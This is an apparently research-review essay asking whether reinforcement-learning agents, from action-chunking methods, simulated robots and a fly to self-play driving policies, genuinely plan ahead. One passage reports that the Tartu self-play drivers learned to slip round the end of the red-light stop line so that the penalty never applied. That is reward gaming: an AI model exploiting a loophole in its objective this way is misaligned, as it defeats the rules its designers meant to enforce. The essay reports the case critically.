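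A longer prefix can win partly because the agent draws a limited number of new candidates each time. If it already has a good continuation, it may not find another as good after the next step, so committing to the one it has can help. If the agent could consider every option, fixing actions in advance would be no better than choosing them later.

An agent may also commit to a longer action sequence because its critic is biased. If the critic has learned from agents that looked first, it will value both "forward" and "forward, then left" at 1, so these values won't show that committing to the longer sequence lowers the agent's return. Chen and colleagues prove that values for different lengths are comparable if each is the return from executing a prefix and then following the same policy. But the critic can still estimate those returns incorrectly when it learns from stored sequences.

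*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains one critic for all chunk lengths. Its target uses the value of the state at the end of a chunk instead of the value of another sampled chunk, which makes the estimates less noisy. It too trains its policy partly to copy a network that imitates recorded behaviour. More recently, *ExRL* (2026) adapts long-chunk policies online by controlling how much of each chunk to execute.

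### Learning chunks without demonstrations

*SEAR* is the closest successor to GPM for studying what reward alone can teach. Its agent starts with an empty buffer and learns online without demonstrations. Like GPM, it estimates a value for every prefix of an action chunk, but it trains on all prefixes at once instead of picking one length at random. The policy also gets a bonus for randomness in every action of the chunk, not just the first.

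On 20 difficult tasks with a simulated robot arm, SEAR succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the best earlier methods. This depended on training the critic on prefixes of chunks, and success fell to about 36% when the critic was trained only on whole chunks. A strong single-action method that was given chunks without SEAR's changes succeeded only about 20% of the time. Chunks are hard to learn from because a chunk of ten actions has ten times as many numbers as a single action. The critic therefore has far more combinations to learn about, and the policy can exploit its mistakes.

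While collecting experience, SEAR executes a random number of actions from each chunk before generating another. This gives the policy practice in states it would otherwise pass through mid-chunk. The agent draws the number in advance, so its actions within each executed piece don't depend on what it sees along the way.

That would avoid the bias if the critic learned only from those pieces. But SEAR, like GPM, cuts its training sequences from the buffer at arbitrary points, so some continue past a point where the agent looked. In the two-door case with two-step chunks, the agent would look in the hall half the time. It would always succeed when it looked, and half the time when it didn't. "Forward, then left" would therefore average 0.75 in the data, still above the true 0.5. The effect is probably small for a simulated robot arm, whose movements are largely predictable.

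After training, the agents did best when they executed two actions from a chunk of five, four to six from a chunk of ten, and seven or eight from a chunk of 20. This is close to the half-length target Zhang and colleagues chose for GPM. Agents that executed only one action at a time often paused and got stuck, but those trained on chunks of five or ten still beat agents trained on single actions. *SEAR* describes its method as the first use of partly executed chunks in model-free reinforcement learning, but GPM's agents could drop a plan halfway in 2022.

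Chunks reduced the amount of experience SEAR needed but not the computing time, because the extra training made each step take about twice as much computation as with SimbaV2, the best single-action method in the comparison. With the same total time for network updates, SimbaV2 could train for a million steps and succeeded 62% of the time, while SEAR could train for only half a million and succeeded 48% of the time.

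*Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2025) modifies soft actor-critic so that the critic receives sequences of actions while the policy still outputs single actions. The agent gets a new observation before every action, so it can't commit to a mistaken sequence, but it has no explicit plan to inspect. It succeeded at most 21% of the time on SEAR's 20 tasks, which suggests that generating whole chunks of actions helped with more than training the critic.

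*Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) keeps an explicit plan but lets the agent adjust it. One network outputs a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and a second network corrects each action based on the current state. According to the paper, the value of a state in the middle of a chunk depends on the chunk and on how much of it remains. The critic receives only the state, so at best it learns an average over the plans the agent might be following.

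It is less clear whether chunks suit tasks that need fast reactions. According to *SEAR*, current chunking methods do not work for locomotion, because even using chunks only during training makes the collected experience worse. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) found otherwise with contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognise the states that tend to follow an action. Across its online locomotion and navigation tasks, chunks raised the average success rate by 93% and time spent at the goal by 111%, compared with the same method without them.

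## What has been found in simulated robots and other continuous-control tasks?

GPM's own tests date from 2022, before most of this work on chunks. They mainly show that its agents learn quickly, but not whether they plan. Later studies have looked for plan-like structure in a running robot, a simulated fly and a four-legged robot that walks between coloured squares.

### What GPM's tests measured

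Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with seven other methods on 11 tasks from Gym, a standard library of test environments. The tasks included swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, rocking a weak car out of a valley, walking on two legs, and moving objects with a robot arm. GPM's plans were ten steps long for the car task and three for all the others.

The other seven methods were plain soft actor-critic, five extensions of it, and Dreamer. Four of the extensions repeated actions, one for a fixed number of steps, one for random periods during exploration, one (TempoRL) for a learned number of steps, and one (TAAC) for as long as repeating still looked good enough. The fifth rewarded the agent for curiosity. Dreamer learns a model of its world and uses it to train a policy.

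The main results are curves of the agent's return against its amount of experience. Soft actor-critic did reasonably well on most tasks, but it needed a lot of experience and its results varied widely. Fixed repetition helped with two-legged walking and pushing objects, but not with balancing a pole. TempoRL and TAAC consistently improved on soft actor-critic. GPM learned even faster on some tasks, and by the end of training it matched or beat the other methods.

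A return curve measures how fast an agent learns and how good it becomes, and GPM could do better on both just by exploring better. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the states that agents visited while learning to swing up the pendulum. Early in training, GPM and the other persistent methods covered far more states than soft actor-critic did. But an untrained GPM agent starts by roughly repeating its first action, so its early coverage comes largely from its design. Later in training, GPM found the upright position sooner than the others. This reflects learning, though better value estimates could explain it.

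In the first of four further experiments that varied GPM itself, Zhang and colleagues changed the plan length while keeping the target for commitment at 1.5 steps. Performance hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the value of long plans, because with such a low target the agents probably didn't follow them for long.

In the second experiment, they fixed the plan length at five and varied the commitment target. Performance was again fairly stable, so the plans were good enough to follow for longer, but doing so brought no clear benefit.

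The third experiment made the agent replan at every step, as in model-predictive control, so that it used only the first action of each plan. This version did worse than normal GPM. The comparison isolates the effect of persistence, but it doesn't show that the later actions in a plan were well chosen, because an agent that replans at every step also draws new noise each time and so loses the advantage that correlated noise provides.

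The fourth experiment is the most relevant to planning. One agent executed each GPM plan to the end before making another, and a second agent repeated a single action for the same number of steps. Neither could react to new observations during those steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of following a plan rather than repeating an action. In the spacecraft task, repeating an action worked much worse as the number of steps grew, while GPM's performance stayed stable over a wide range of plan lengths.

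To land well without new observations, an agent needs later actions that suit states it hasn't seen yet. GPM's generator must therefore have learned something about how the spacecraft moves. But it might use a learned routine for each kind of situation, without comparing alternatives as it acts. Zhang and colleagues measured only the return in this task, and didn't test whether the agent would change its plan if the landing pad moved partway through.

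### A gait with ten phases

An agent's movements can also look planned because they follow a regular order. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated robot that runs on one front leg and one back leg. They trained its policy with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. The policy has no memory. It receives 17 numbers describing the robot's height, angles and speeds, and outputs six joint torques.

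Yasui and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of running. They placed each state on a two-dimensional map so that similar states were close together, then grouped the states into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they measured how uncertain the next cluster was, given the current one:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i)

Here p(i) is the share of states in cluster i, and p(j | i) is the probability that cluster j comes next. H is zero if each cluster has only one possible successor. H was lowest with ten clusters, out of all numbers from 2 to 20.

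The clusters, which the paper calls phases, form a recognisable stride. The robot is in the air in phase 0 and lands on its front leg in phase 1. It pulls in its back leg, leans backwards, and takes off again in phase 5. In 276 cases it then went straight back to phase 0. In another 244 it leaned further back (phase 6), landed on its back leg or both legs, and jumped again before returning to phase 0.

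To explain this branch, Yasui and colleagues approximated the policy in each phase with a simpler model that adds up the separate effects of the 17 inputs. Before the longer route, the body's rotation speed affected the torques more strongly. They suggest that the policy has learned an internal phase structure and chooses its next phase according to this momentum.

Their evidence doesn't establish either point. The clusters describe the robot's body, not the activations of its network. A fixed reaction would also produce a repeating order. If the robot returns to nearly the same posture and speed, the policy outputs nearly the same torques, and nearly the same movement follows. A mechanical toy walking down a slope also goes through its phases in order, without a motor or a computer.

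Similarly, physics and moment-to-moment corrections could produce the branch's two routes, since a body that rotates faster at take-off will land differently. Yasui and colleagues describe the longer route as what seems to happen when the robot fails to get back to phase 0, which sounds more like recovering from a stumble than choosing another route.

Most phases also last only one time step, while a stride takes about six, or ten on the longer route. According to the published transition counts, the robot stayed in the same cluster on only about 5% of time steps. Yasui and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the order most predictable, so some of the regularity comes from their method.

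This policy has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one step to the next. It could in principle still look ahead at each step, since a network might compute the consequences of an action in a single pass, but the study didn't test for that.

### Turns that a decoder can predict

A recurrent network could store an intention between steps. In October 2026, Kutscher and colleagues used such networks to control a detailed simulation of a fruit fly. Every tenth of a second, the network picked one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Built-in controllers then moved the legs, so the network had to learn only which movement to choose.

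Kutscher and colleagues trained 20 agents with no external task. Each had a different intrinsic reward, which a program calculates from the agent's own experience. One method, MAX, rewards an agent for reaching situations where 32 learned models make different predictions about what will happen. Another, DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), gives the agent one of 50 arbitrary skill numbers at the start of each episode and rewards it if a second network can identify the active skill from the agent's sensory state. This encourages the agent to behave in a distinct way for each number.

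After training, Kutscher and colleagues fixed each simulated fly in place on a ball that it could turn with its legs, with no light or smells. This copied an experiment in which Brezovec and colleagues recorded the brains of nine real flies. Each agent completed nine 30-minute runs. Kutscher and colleagues then trained a linear decoder to predict whether a turn would go left or right from the agent's hidden activations 15 to 8 seconds before the turn. A second decoder used only the ball's movement over the same period.

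The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on left turns and the accuracy on right turns, so guessing gives 50%.

| Subject | From brain or hidden activity | From movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| MAX | 50.0% | 92.2% |

Nine of the 20 agents have no score because they never turned or turned in only one direction.

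A high score from movement alone weakens any claim that the hidden activity contains an intention, because that activity may only reflect how the fly is moving now. For MAX, the hidden-activity decoder did no better than guessing, and even 90% accuracy would have added nothing to what could be decoded from movement alone.

The 92.2% for MAX is fragile because the agent made only four left turns, compared with 18,486 right turns. Balanced accuracy gives those four turns as much weight as all the right turns combined. A score of 92.2% means the decoder classified all four correctly, along with about 84% of the right turns. Only one of the nine runs contained turns in both directions, so the decoder may have picked up something unusual about that run.

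DIAYN is a better candidate, though the decoder did only three points better with its hidden activity than with its raw body sensors. Each run used a single skill for all 30 minutes, and Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns from all nine runs. A decoder could therefore do well by identifying the active skill and predicting that skill's usual direction. The skill is easy to identify because the network receives its number as an input.

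The differences between skills were large. In a run one standard deviation from an even split, turns in one direction outnumbered turns in the other by about ten to one. If the preferences were normally distributed with this spread, and every run had the same number of turns, guessing the direction from the skill alone would be correct about 80% of the time. This rough estimate is close to the decoder's 82.1%.

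The real flies raise the same problem. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. The published counts for all nine flies imply that a rule based only on which fly was turning could reach a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Brezovec and colleagues attributed part of these preferences to small differences in how they had mounted the flies on the ball.

The training schedule also makes a specific plan unlikely. Training episodes lasted at most five seconds, and the program reset the network's memory at the start of each one, so the agent could never form an intention in training and carry it out eight seconds later. A steady preference for one direction needs no such practice and would continue for as long as the skill stayed the same.

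Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the hidden activity represents an ongoing strategy rather than individual movements. That fits the results, but a strategy of mostly turning left is closer to a habit than to a plan for the next turn. A better test would be to predict the direction of turns within a single run, where the skill can't help with the prediction. Another would be to change the hidden activity and check whether the later turn changed too.

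### A robot that walks from goal to goal

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found clearer structure in the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The ant walks on a four-by-four grid with four coloured squares and one wall. In the test task, it must visit all four colours in a set order. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise. The attempt ends if it enters the wall or reaches a colour out of order.

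Training had three stages. First, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a recurrent sequence model on recordings of expert ants completing easier tasks. The model learned to predict each expert's next action and observation. The recordings didn't include the colour each ant was heading for.

They then froze this model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the model's activations about halfway through its layers. The metacontroller produces a short code z that determines the change. At each step, a switch β between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old code to replace with a newly proposed one, z̃:

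zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

When β is 0, the metacontroller keeps the old code, and when β is 1, it switches to the new one. Training rewarded the metacontroller for helping the frozen model predict the expert's actions, and penalised it for putting too much information into the codes. Nobody labelled the goals or marked when they changed, but after training, β stayed near 0 for long periods and jumped to about 1 when the ant began heading for a new colour.

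The option-critic method tends to lose this kind of sparse switching, and here the switching depended on freezing the first model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the switch usually fired only once, at the very start.

In the last stage, a new policy learned through reinforcement learning to choose codes, making a new choice only when the switch fired. The sequence model on its own would have completed the test tasks about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Neither it nor an older method for discovering subgoals learned the tasks within a million episodes, but the new policy reached a high success rate. Kobayashi and colleagues report this rate relative to that of the experts, which completed 70% of attempts at the test task, so a score of 1 means a 70% success rate.

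This result depended on the metacontroller switching infrequently. When the researchers forced it to switch at every step, the agent had some success at first but didn't improve. With infrequent switching, a whole attempt depends on only a few choices, so it's easier to work out which of them led to the reward.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the codes cause the behaviour. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them in new layouts while the ant was walking. In some examples, the ant turned round and headed for that colour. Overall, inserting a code raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that the ant had never visited in that order during training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the ant goes, but even with a code inserted, it failed to reach the chosen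 colour in most attempts.

This structure came from training on recorded expert behaviour, not from interaction alone. The sequence model and the metacontroller both learned from the recordings, and the metacontroller also had access to the rest of each recording during training. In every square, the experts had received the direction of the shortest path and a reward for moving that way. Their recordings are close to plan labels, since they show mostly successful routes and omit only the goals. The sequence model also learned to predict observations, so it contains a trained model of the world. The metacontroller learned on its own only how to divide the experts' behaviour into parts that an agent could reuse.

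### How the four cases compare

The working list of features gives a different result for each agent.

| Feature | GPM on Gym tasks | HalfCheetah | Fly trained with DIAYN | Ant with metacontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extends over time | Yes, by design | Not shown | A lasting preference, but no specific turn | Yes, until the next switch |
| Directed at an outcome | Probably, since whole plans worked in the spacecraft task | Not tested separately from running itself | No particular destination | Yes, a coloured square |
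| Held by default | Hardly at all with three-step plans | No, because the policy has no memory | Yes, but the program fixes the skill | Yes, through a learned switch |
| Revised for reasons | The program compares values, but no one tested its revisions | Corrections to the body's movement are enough | Not tested | Switches on arrival, but no one tested a blocked route |
| Causes the action | Yes, by design | No plan identified | No one altered the hidden activity | Yes, to a modest extent |

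Of the four, the ant meets the most criteria through learning, but it is also the only one that learned from expert behaviour. GPM's agents had no expert examples, and their success with whole plans in the spacecraft task is the best evidence here that reward alone can teach an agent a useful sequence of future actions. GPM's driving agent made much longer plans, which can be compared with the route the car takes.

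## What has been found in driving?

GPM's driving agent plans 20 steps ahead instead of three. Each step of its plan is a place on the road, so anyone can draw the plan on a map. Zhang and colleagues use these drawings as their main evidence that planning can emerge from reward. Later driving agents learned from much more experience, and some seem more far-sighted than GPM, although several of them output no plan.

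### One second of road

Zhang and colleagues trained their agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a map called Town01 that measures about 410 by 344 metres. In each episode, the agent started at a random place on the road and had to drive to a random goal and stop there. It shared the town with 20 other cars on autopilot and 20 pedestrians.

Twenty times a second, the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image from a front camera, measurements of its own motion, its previous action and the position of the goal. It also received the positions of eight waypoints 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 metres ahead on the route to the goal.

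The agent's action is a setpoint, a target position up to 20 metres away in each direction. A conventional controller converts this into steering, throttle and braking. A plan contains 20 setpoints, one for each step, and covers one second. The network outputs only a few of them, and the program fills in the rest along straight lines.

The agent earned reward at each step for the distance it covered along the route, and another 100 for stopping at the goal. It lost half of what it had earned so far in the episode for a collision and 30% for running a red light, up to 20 in each case. Penalties were therefore small for a beginner, since an agent that had earned 10 lost only 5 for a crash. No part of the reward depended on the plan.

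At the start of training, the plans pointed almost evenly in all directions. Forward plans then became more common. Shorter plans appeared next, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as adjustments of speed, followed by longer plans and curved ones for turning. By the end, most plans went forward or turned. The car made reasonable turns after about 100 training episodes and drove routes with several turns after about 150. GPM learned faster than the methods it was compared with, and its final return was at least competitive with theirs.

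Zhang and colleagues also show one episode in detail. The agent adopts a roughly straight plan and keeps it for several steps, then switches to one that takes it past a car in front and keeps that one too. As it approaches a junction, it adopts a plan that curves to the right, and it is still following this plan in two later frames as it turns. It then replaces its plan twice more. The researchers call this "emerged planning" because the agent learned it from interaction without direct supervision.

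### What the drawings leave open

The straight shape of the early plans was built in, but the preference for going forward and the curves were learned. It is harder to tell whether the curves are planned turns, for three reasons.

First, the agent could see its route. At 36 km/h, a car covers ten metres during a one-second plan, and the waypoints at 1, 3 and 10 metres already mark out that stretch of road. A network that learned to place its setpoints near the waypoints would produce a curved plan at every bend. The waypoints aren't plan labels, since training didn't penalise the agent for leaving them, but they give it much of the answer as an input. Researchers could compare GPM's plans with a smooth curve through the waypoints, as well as with the constant-velocity baseline. If the plans predict the car's path at junctions no better than the curve does, they add nothing to the route. Researchers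 could also park a car on the route. A plan that bends around it has to depart from the waypoints, so the bend must come from the camera input. The plan past the car in the published episode may be an example of this, but a single case with no comparison can't establish it.

The second reason is that a setpoint is a target, not a prediction of where the car will be. Before the controller uses a setpoint, the simulator moves it three metres closer to the car, so any setpoint within three metres is an instruction to stop. A setpoint that keeps the car moving must be more than three metres away, and the car would have to exceed 216 km/h to reach it in one twentieth of a second. The plotted line therefore runs ahead of the car and may cut corners that the car does not. To find out where a plan would take the car, researchers could save the state of the simulator, let the controller follow all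 20 setpoints without replanning, and compare the resulting path with the one the car actually took.

The third doubt is whether the switches show decisions. A switch shows a decision only if the old plan still had steps left, and even then the switch depends on a threshold that the program adjusts so that plans last about half a second. Counting the steps left at each switch would separate switches forced by the end of a plan from the rest. Placing cars on the planned path and just beside it could then show whether those other switches happen for a reason.

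The reward also reduces the need for long look-ahead. The agent received a reward for every metre of progress, much as the 1993 toy car did for each step towards the light, so an agent that considered only the next few metres could do well on most of the route. Red lights and slower traffic require more foresight, but good value estimates can provide that too.

### Far-sighted driving without a plan to inspect

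GPM has a visible plan whose role is uncertain, and the policy trained in the Gigaflow simulator has the opposite problem. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained this single policy through self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. The policy controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated world with up to 150 of them. Gigaflow represents the world as objects and points along the road instead of camera images, which makes it fast enough to simulate 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days.

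The reward combined terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying traffic lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each agent had different weights for these terms and received them as input, so the same network could drive cautiously or aggressively. Training used no human driving data, but the policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recordings of real traffic. In a long simulation with cautious settings, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

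Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the policy shows "long-horizon planning" without any planning or search modules. In their clearest example, a car drives to its goal in about 20 seconds when the road is clear. When they block its usual route 156 metres away, the car takes a different route. It would have taken about 16 seconds to reach the obstruction at 36 km/h, so the car changes route well in advance.

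In other tests, a nearby car followed one of two scripts while everything else stayed the same. An agent that needed to turn round made a three-point turn if an oncoming car stopped for it, and drove round the block if it didn't. Driving round the block takes several turns, some of which lead away from the goal, so a light-seeking reflex would have trouble with it. The choice of manoeuvre also depended on the vehicle. A slender one squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

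These behaviours are directed at an outcome and change when relevant circumstances change. They also extend well beyond GPM's one-second plans. But none of the tests shows whether the policy compares routes as it drives. The policy is a feed-forward network, so it has no memory and computes each action in one pass from the current observation. During more than a trillion simulated steps, it could have learned that a blocked road ahead makes turning off the better action, just as the commuter's value estimate for the highway exit came to reflect a slow road beyond it.

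Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also show that the obstruction lowers the critic's value estimates along the approach to it, which is good evidence that the critic can predict distant trouble. But the critic is a separate network used to guide training, and the policy doesn't use it to choose actions, so these estimates don't show that the policy evaluates anything.

Gigaflow's developers argue that planners that output a trajectory often have trouble with events beyond its end, whereas their policy learned directly from long-term return and has no fixed horizon. By that standard, the lack of an explicit trajectory is an advantage. In Guez and colleagues' terms, Gigaflow shows foresight, but its look-ahead remains untested. This could be tested by offering the car two detours on an unfamiliar map and gradually lengthening the shorter one. A policy that compares routes should switch at about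 the point where the other detour becomes quicker. A policy that relies on simpler cues, such as which turning comes first, would often switch at the wrong point or not at all.

### A smaller driver in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map with 436 km of lanes in Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Each training episode placed 32 agents in an area of 200 by 200 metres for 20 to 40 seconds. Each agent had up to eight waypoints to reach, about five seconds of driving apart, and could see the next two.

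They trained two small networks, each with roughly a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. One has a memory because it includes an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The other is a Transformer, a network that relates all its inputs to each other, and receives only the current state. On one set of CARLA routes, the Transformer achieved a driving score of 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow's policy achieved 93. Gigaflow's policy had also trained on about 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57 for the Transformer.

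Sisask and colleagues tested only the Transformer on traffic rules because they had to judge the driving by eye. In 128 scenarios, the car started in the wrong lane for a turn at a junction, and in 127 it changed lanes before turning. The reward has no term for turning from the correct lane, so the agent must have learned this from other consequences, perhaps the collisions caused by turning across another lane.

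Before right turns, the car started a gradual lane change almost immediately in about 90% of cases, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds beforehand. An early lane change looks more like preparation, but it could also come from a general preference for the right-hand lane. Running the same scenarios with the waypoint straight ahead would show whether the car moves right anyway. The late changes are easier to explain as a reaction to a nearby junction, although waiting has little downside for the agent when the other lane is free.

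Another 63 scenarios tested which car gives way. A car on a main road and a car on a side road were on course to collide at a junction, where a line across the side road meant that the side-road car should wait. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the line from the agents changed the outcome only once. The agents had learned to avoid each other but showed no sign of having learned the rule. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding rewards or some human data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

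The agents also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The penalty applied only to crossing the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. The car sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and carried on. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. No one designed or demonstrated it, and its first step is useful only because of the steps that follow. Reward clearly produced a coordinated sequence of actions here, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the network represented that sequence in advance.

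### Giving up a turn

The Tartu policies did worst at staying on their routes in CARLA. They left the route in 45% of scenarios, usually by going the wrong way at a junction. This often seemed to happen when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In one example, the car began to turn right towards its waypoint, then abandoned the turn and went back to the main road. In another 17% of scenarios, the car got stuck. Some of these cases began when it tried to pass the vehicle in front and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and neither tried to end the standoff.

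Abandoning a blocked turn can be reasonable. Gigaflow's car did something similar when it took another route, and it still reached its goal. The Tartu car gave up the turn without finding another way to the waypoint. A human driver who intended to turn would probably have waited for the queue to move, or at least gone round the block and tried again.

On all three sets of CARLA routes, the network with the LSTM left its route roughly two to three times as often as the Transformer, which had no memory. Giving a network memory therefore isn't enough to make it stick to its route. The comparison doesn't show that memory made things worse, because the two networks differ in other ways too. Sisask and colleagues also point out that neither network had trained on CARLA's maps.

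### Can a policy without memory have a plan?

The Transformer computes each action from scratch, ten times a second, yet it completes lane changes that take several seconds. Much of this persistence could come from the car's situation. The waypoint stays in the agent's input until the car reaches it, as the toy car's goal unit did. The agent also observes its distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. A car halfway into the left lane and pointing left is in a different state from one driving straight, and the best action from there is often to finish the lane change.

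The same explanation may work for the junctions. If one car happens to arrive slightly ahead and the other slows down a little, the gap between them grows. At the next step, the first car has more reason to go and the second has more reason to wait. The decision persists because it has changed the cars' positions and speeds, so neither car has to remember it.

Whether this counts as a plan depends on which feature of planning matters. A model-predictive controller also recomputes at every step, so recomputing doesn't rule out planning. But the controller demonstrably compares future sequences, and no one has checked whether the Transformer does. The Transformer can't have an internal commitment in Bratman's sense, because an earlier decision can influence it only through its effects on the world. If two cars arrive in exactly the same state, the network gives both the same probabilities for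 their next action, even if one had been going to turn and the other to go straight.

To separate these sources of persistence, researchers could wait until the car has begun to change lanes and then replace its waypoint with one straight ahead. The Transformer should respond at once, unless the car's position and angle make it worthwhile to continue the lane change. The network with the LSTM might continue for a while, and if it did, researchers could check whether its hidden state still encoded the original lane change. They could also hide the waypoint briefly instead of moving it. A network that had stored its destination could keep driving towards it, while the Transformer would have lost that information.

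So far, the Tartu tests indicate that the policy anticipates turns and can carry out manoeuvres that last longer than any of its computations. These results can be explained without assuming that the policy has already chosen its later actions when it starts a manoeuvre.

### Trajectories from a teacher

Several systems from 2026 combine self-play or other reinforcement learning with a policy that sees camera images. Two of them output a trajectory several seconds long. They learn these trajectories by imitation, although their training targets are not human trajectories, so they differ from GPM in more than size.

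The first, *DriveZero* (2026), comes from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi. The team trains a teacher policy by reinforcement learning on a structured description of the scene. The teacher outputs only immediate controls, namely how quickly to change the car's acceleration and the angle of its wheels. The team then freezes the teacher and lets it drive 20 steps from each recorded scene. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's path from camera images.

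The student therefore learns from plan labels, although no human drew them and the teacher never output a plan. The teacher made 20 separate decisions, each after a fresh observation, and the student learns to predict the resulting path all at once. Human driving also influences training indirectly, because the scenes come from recordings of real traffic and, while the teacher is learning, its goals are places that the human driver later reached.

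The student produces 64 candidate trajectories. Each training example moves only the candidate closest to the teacher's path towards that path, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network, which learned from a driving benchmark's scoring rule, predicts how safe, comfortable and efficient each candidate would be, and the car follows the candidate with the best total. On that benchmark, the student scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with additional simulated data.

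The student fits Bush and colleagues' account of planning better than anything in Gigaflow's published tests does, because it forms several possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and uses the predictions to choose. But its designers specified these steps and supplied targets for the trajectories and the scores, so very little of the planning is emergent.

The teacher can also search when it drives. It samples alternatives to its preferred action, simulates each for five steps with a simple model of the surrounding traffic, and uses its critic to estimate what would follow. It switches to an alternative only if that action scores better than the preferred one by a fixed margin. This margin resembles GPM's threshold, but it favors the policy's current first choice rather than a plan the car has already started. With 64 candidates, the search raised the teacher's average score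 across six tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The small gain suggests that, at least in these tests, the policy had already learned most of what such a short search could add.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, obtain trajectories in a similar way. Their teacher is a version of Gigaflow's policy, and their student sees simple rendered images of boxes and lanes. The student drives every car in the simulation. At each state it reaches, the program copies the simulator, lets the teacher drive all the cars in the copy for a fixed number of steps, and records their paths. The student then learns to output those paths. Because the student does the driving, it gets labels for situations its own mistakes lead to, including ones a skilled driver would rarely enter.

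Rowe and colleagues didn't train the student directly on reward. As their reason, they cite a test with a smaller network that output controls, where reinforcement learning from images needed about 3,000 times as much experience as imitation to reach the same level of driving. They call using reinforcement learning to train an image-based policy with "native trajectory outputs" an open challenge for their simulator. GPM did this in 2022 on a small scale, with tiny images and a single town. Neither Rowe and colleagues' work nor *DriveZero* reports a comparable result at the scale of these newer systems.

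Their student also replans at every step, like a model-predictive controller, and nothing in its design favours the old plan.

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a teacher trained through self-play, but its student outputs one action at a time, so there is no planned trajectory to label. The student learns to match the teacher's action probabilities and to group similar scenes internally as the teacher does. The benchmark judged comfort and collision risk from a car's planned trajectory, so Xiong and colleagues changed these measures to use the path the car actually drove. They argue that this is the better test anyway, since a policy may never follow the plan it outputs.

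| System | What the driving network outputs | What directly trains that output |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 20 setpoints | A critic's estimate of the return |
| Gigaflow and the Tartu networks | One action | Reward from self-play |
| DriveZero's student | 64 scored trajectories | The path of a teacher trained on reward, and a benchmark's scoring rule |
| Rowe and colleagues' student | One trajectory, or 64 scored ones | The path of a teacher trained on reward |
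| TerraTransfer's student | One action | The action probabilities and internal features of a teacher trained on reward |

In this table, only GPM's trajectories were learned from reward, without a teacher's path to copy. The newer students drive better and plan further ahead, but they are evidence that a network can learn to predict what a good reactive driver will do. Even an accurate copy of the teacher's path doesn't show whether the teacher's network represented anything like that path when it set off.

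### When a commitment has a label

Designers can also supply the commitment itself. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) built a system that states a commitment in words and then outputs a three-second trajectory. The commitment, as they call it, is a decision to stop, slow down, keep going or accelerate, together with a target such as the speed to reach. Its training label comes from what an expert driver did over the next three seconds. A program also changes the timing of the expert's path to create an example of each other decision that would have been safe and legal in the same scene. These examples train the network to produce different trajectories for different decisions.

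With this method, the stated decision disagreed with the planned trajectory on 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% in an earlier system, MindDrive. When the researchers forced a different decision, the trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time.

The car's actual motion, however, disagreed with the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. Zhang, Shum and Breckon attribute this to replanning, in which the system makes a new decision at each step that need not resemble the last. Commitment in their sense therefore ties a trajectory to a stated decision at a single moment, whereas Bratman's kind would tie the present decision to later ones.

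Another system, SimLingo, shows the opposite pattern. Its stated decisions disagreed with its planned trajectories on 49.3% of frames but with its actual motion on only 21.0%. Agreement between a statement and a plan therefore doesn't show whether either describes what the car will do.

The same measurement would be informative for GPM. Researchers could sort its plans into classes, such as going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping, and count how often the car's motion over the next second fell into a different class. They could then repeat the count with a version that replans at every step. If GPM's threshold produces commitment, the original should follow its plans more often than this version does. Some mismatches would be good decisions, such as braking for a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, so the count should separate changes that followed relevant new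 information from those that didn't.

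## Can a network that outputs one action at a time hold a plan inside?

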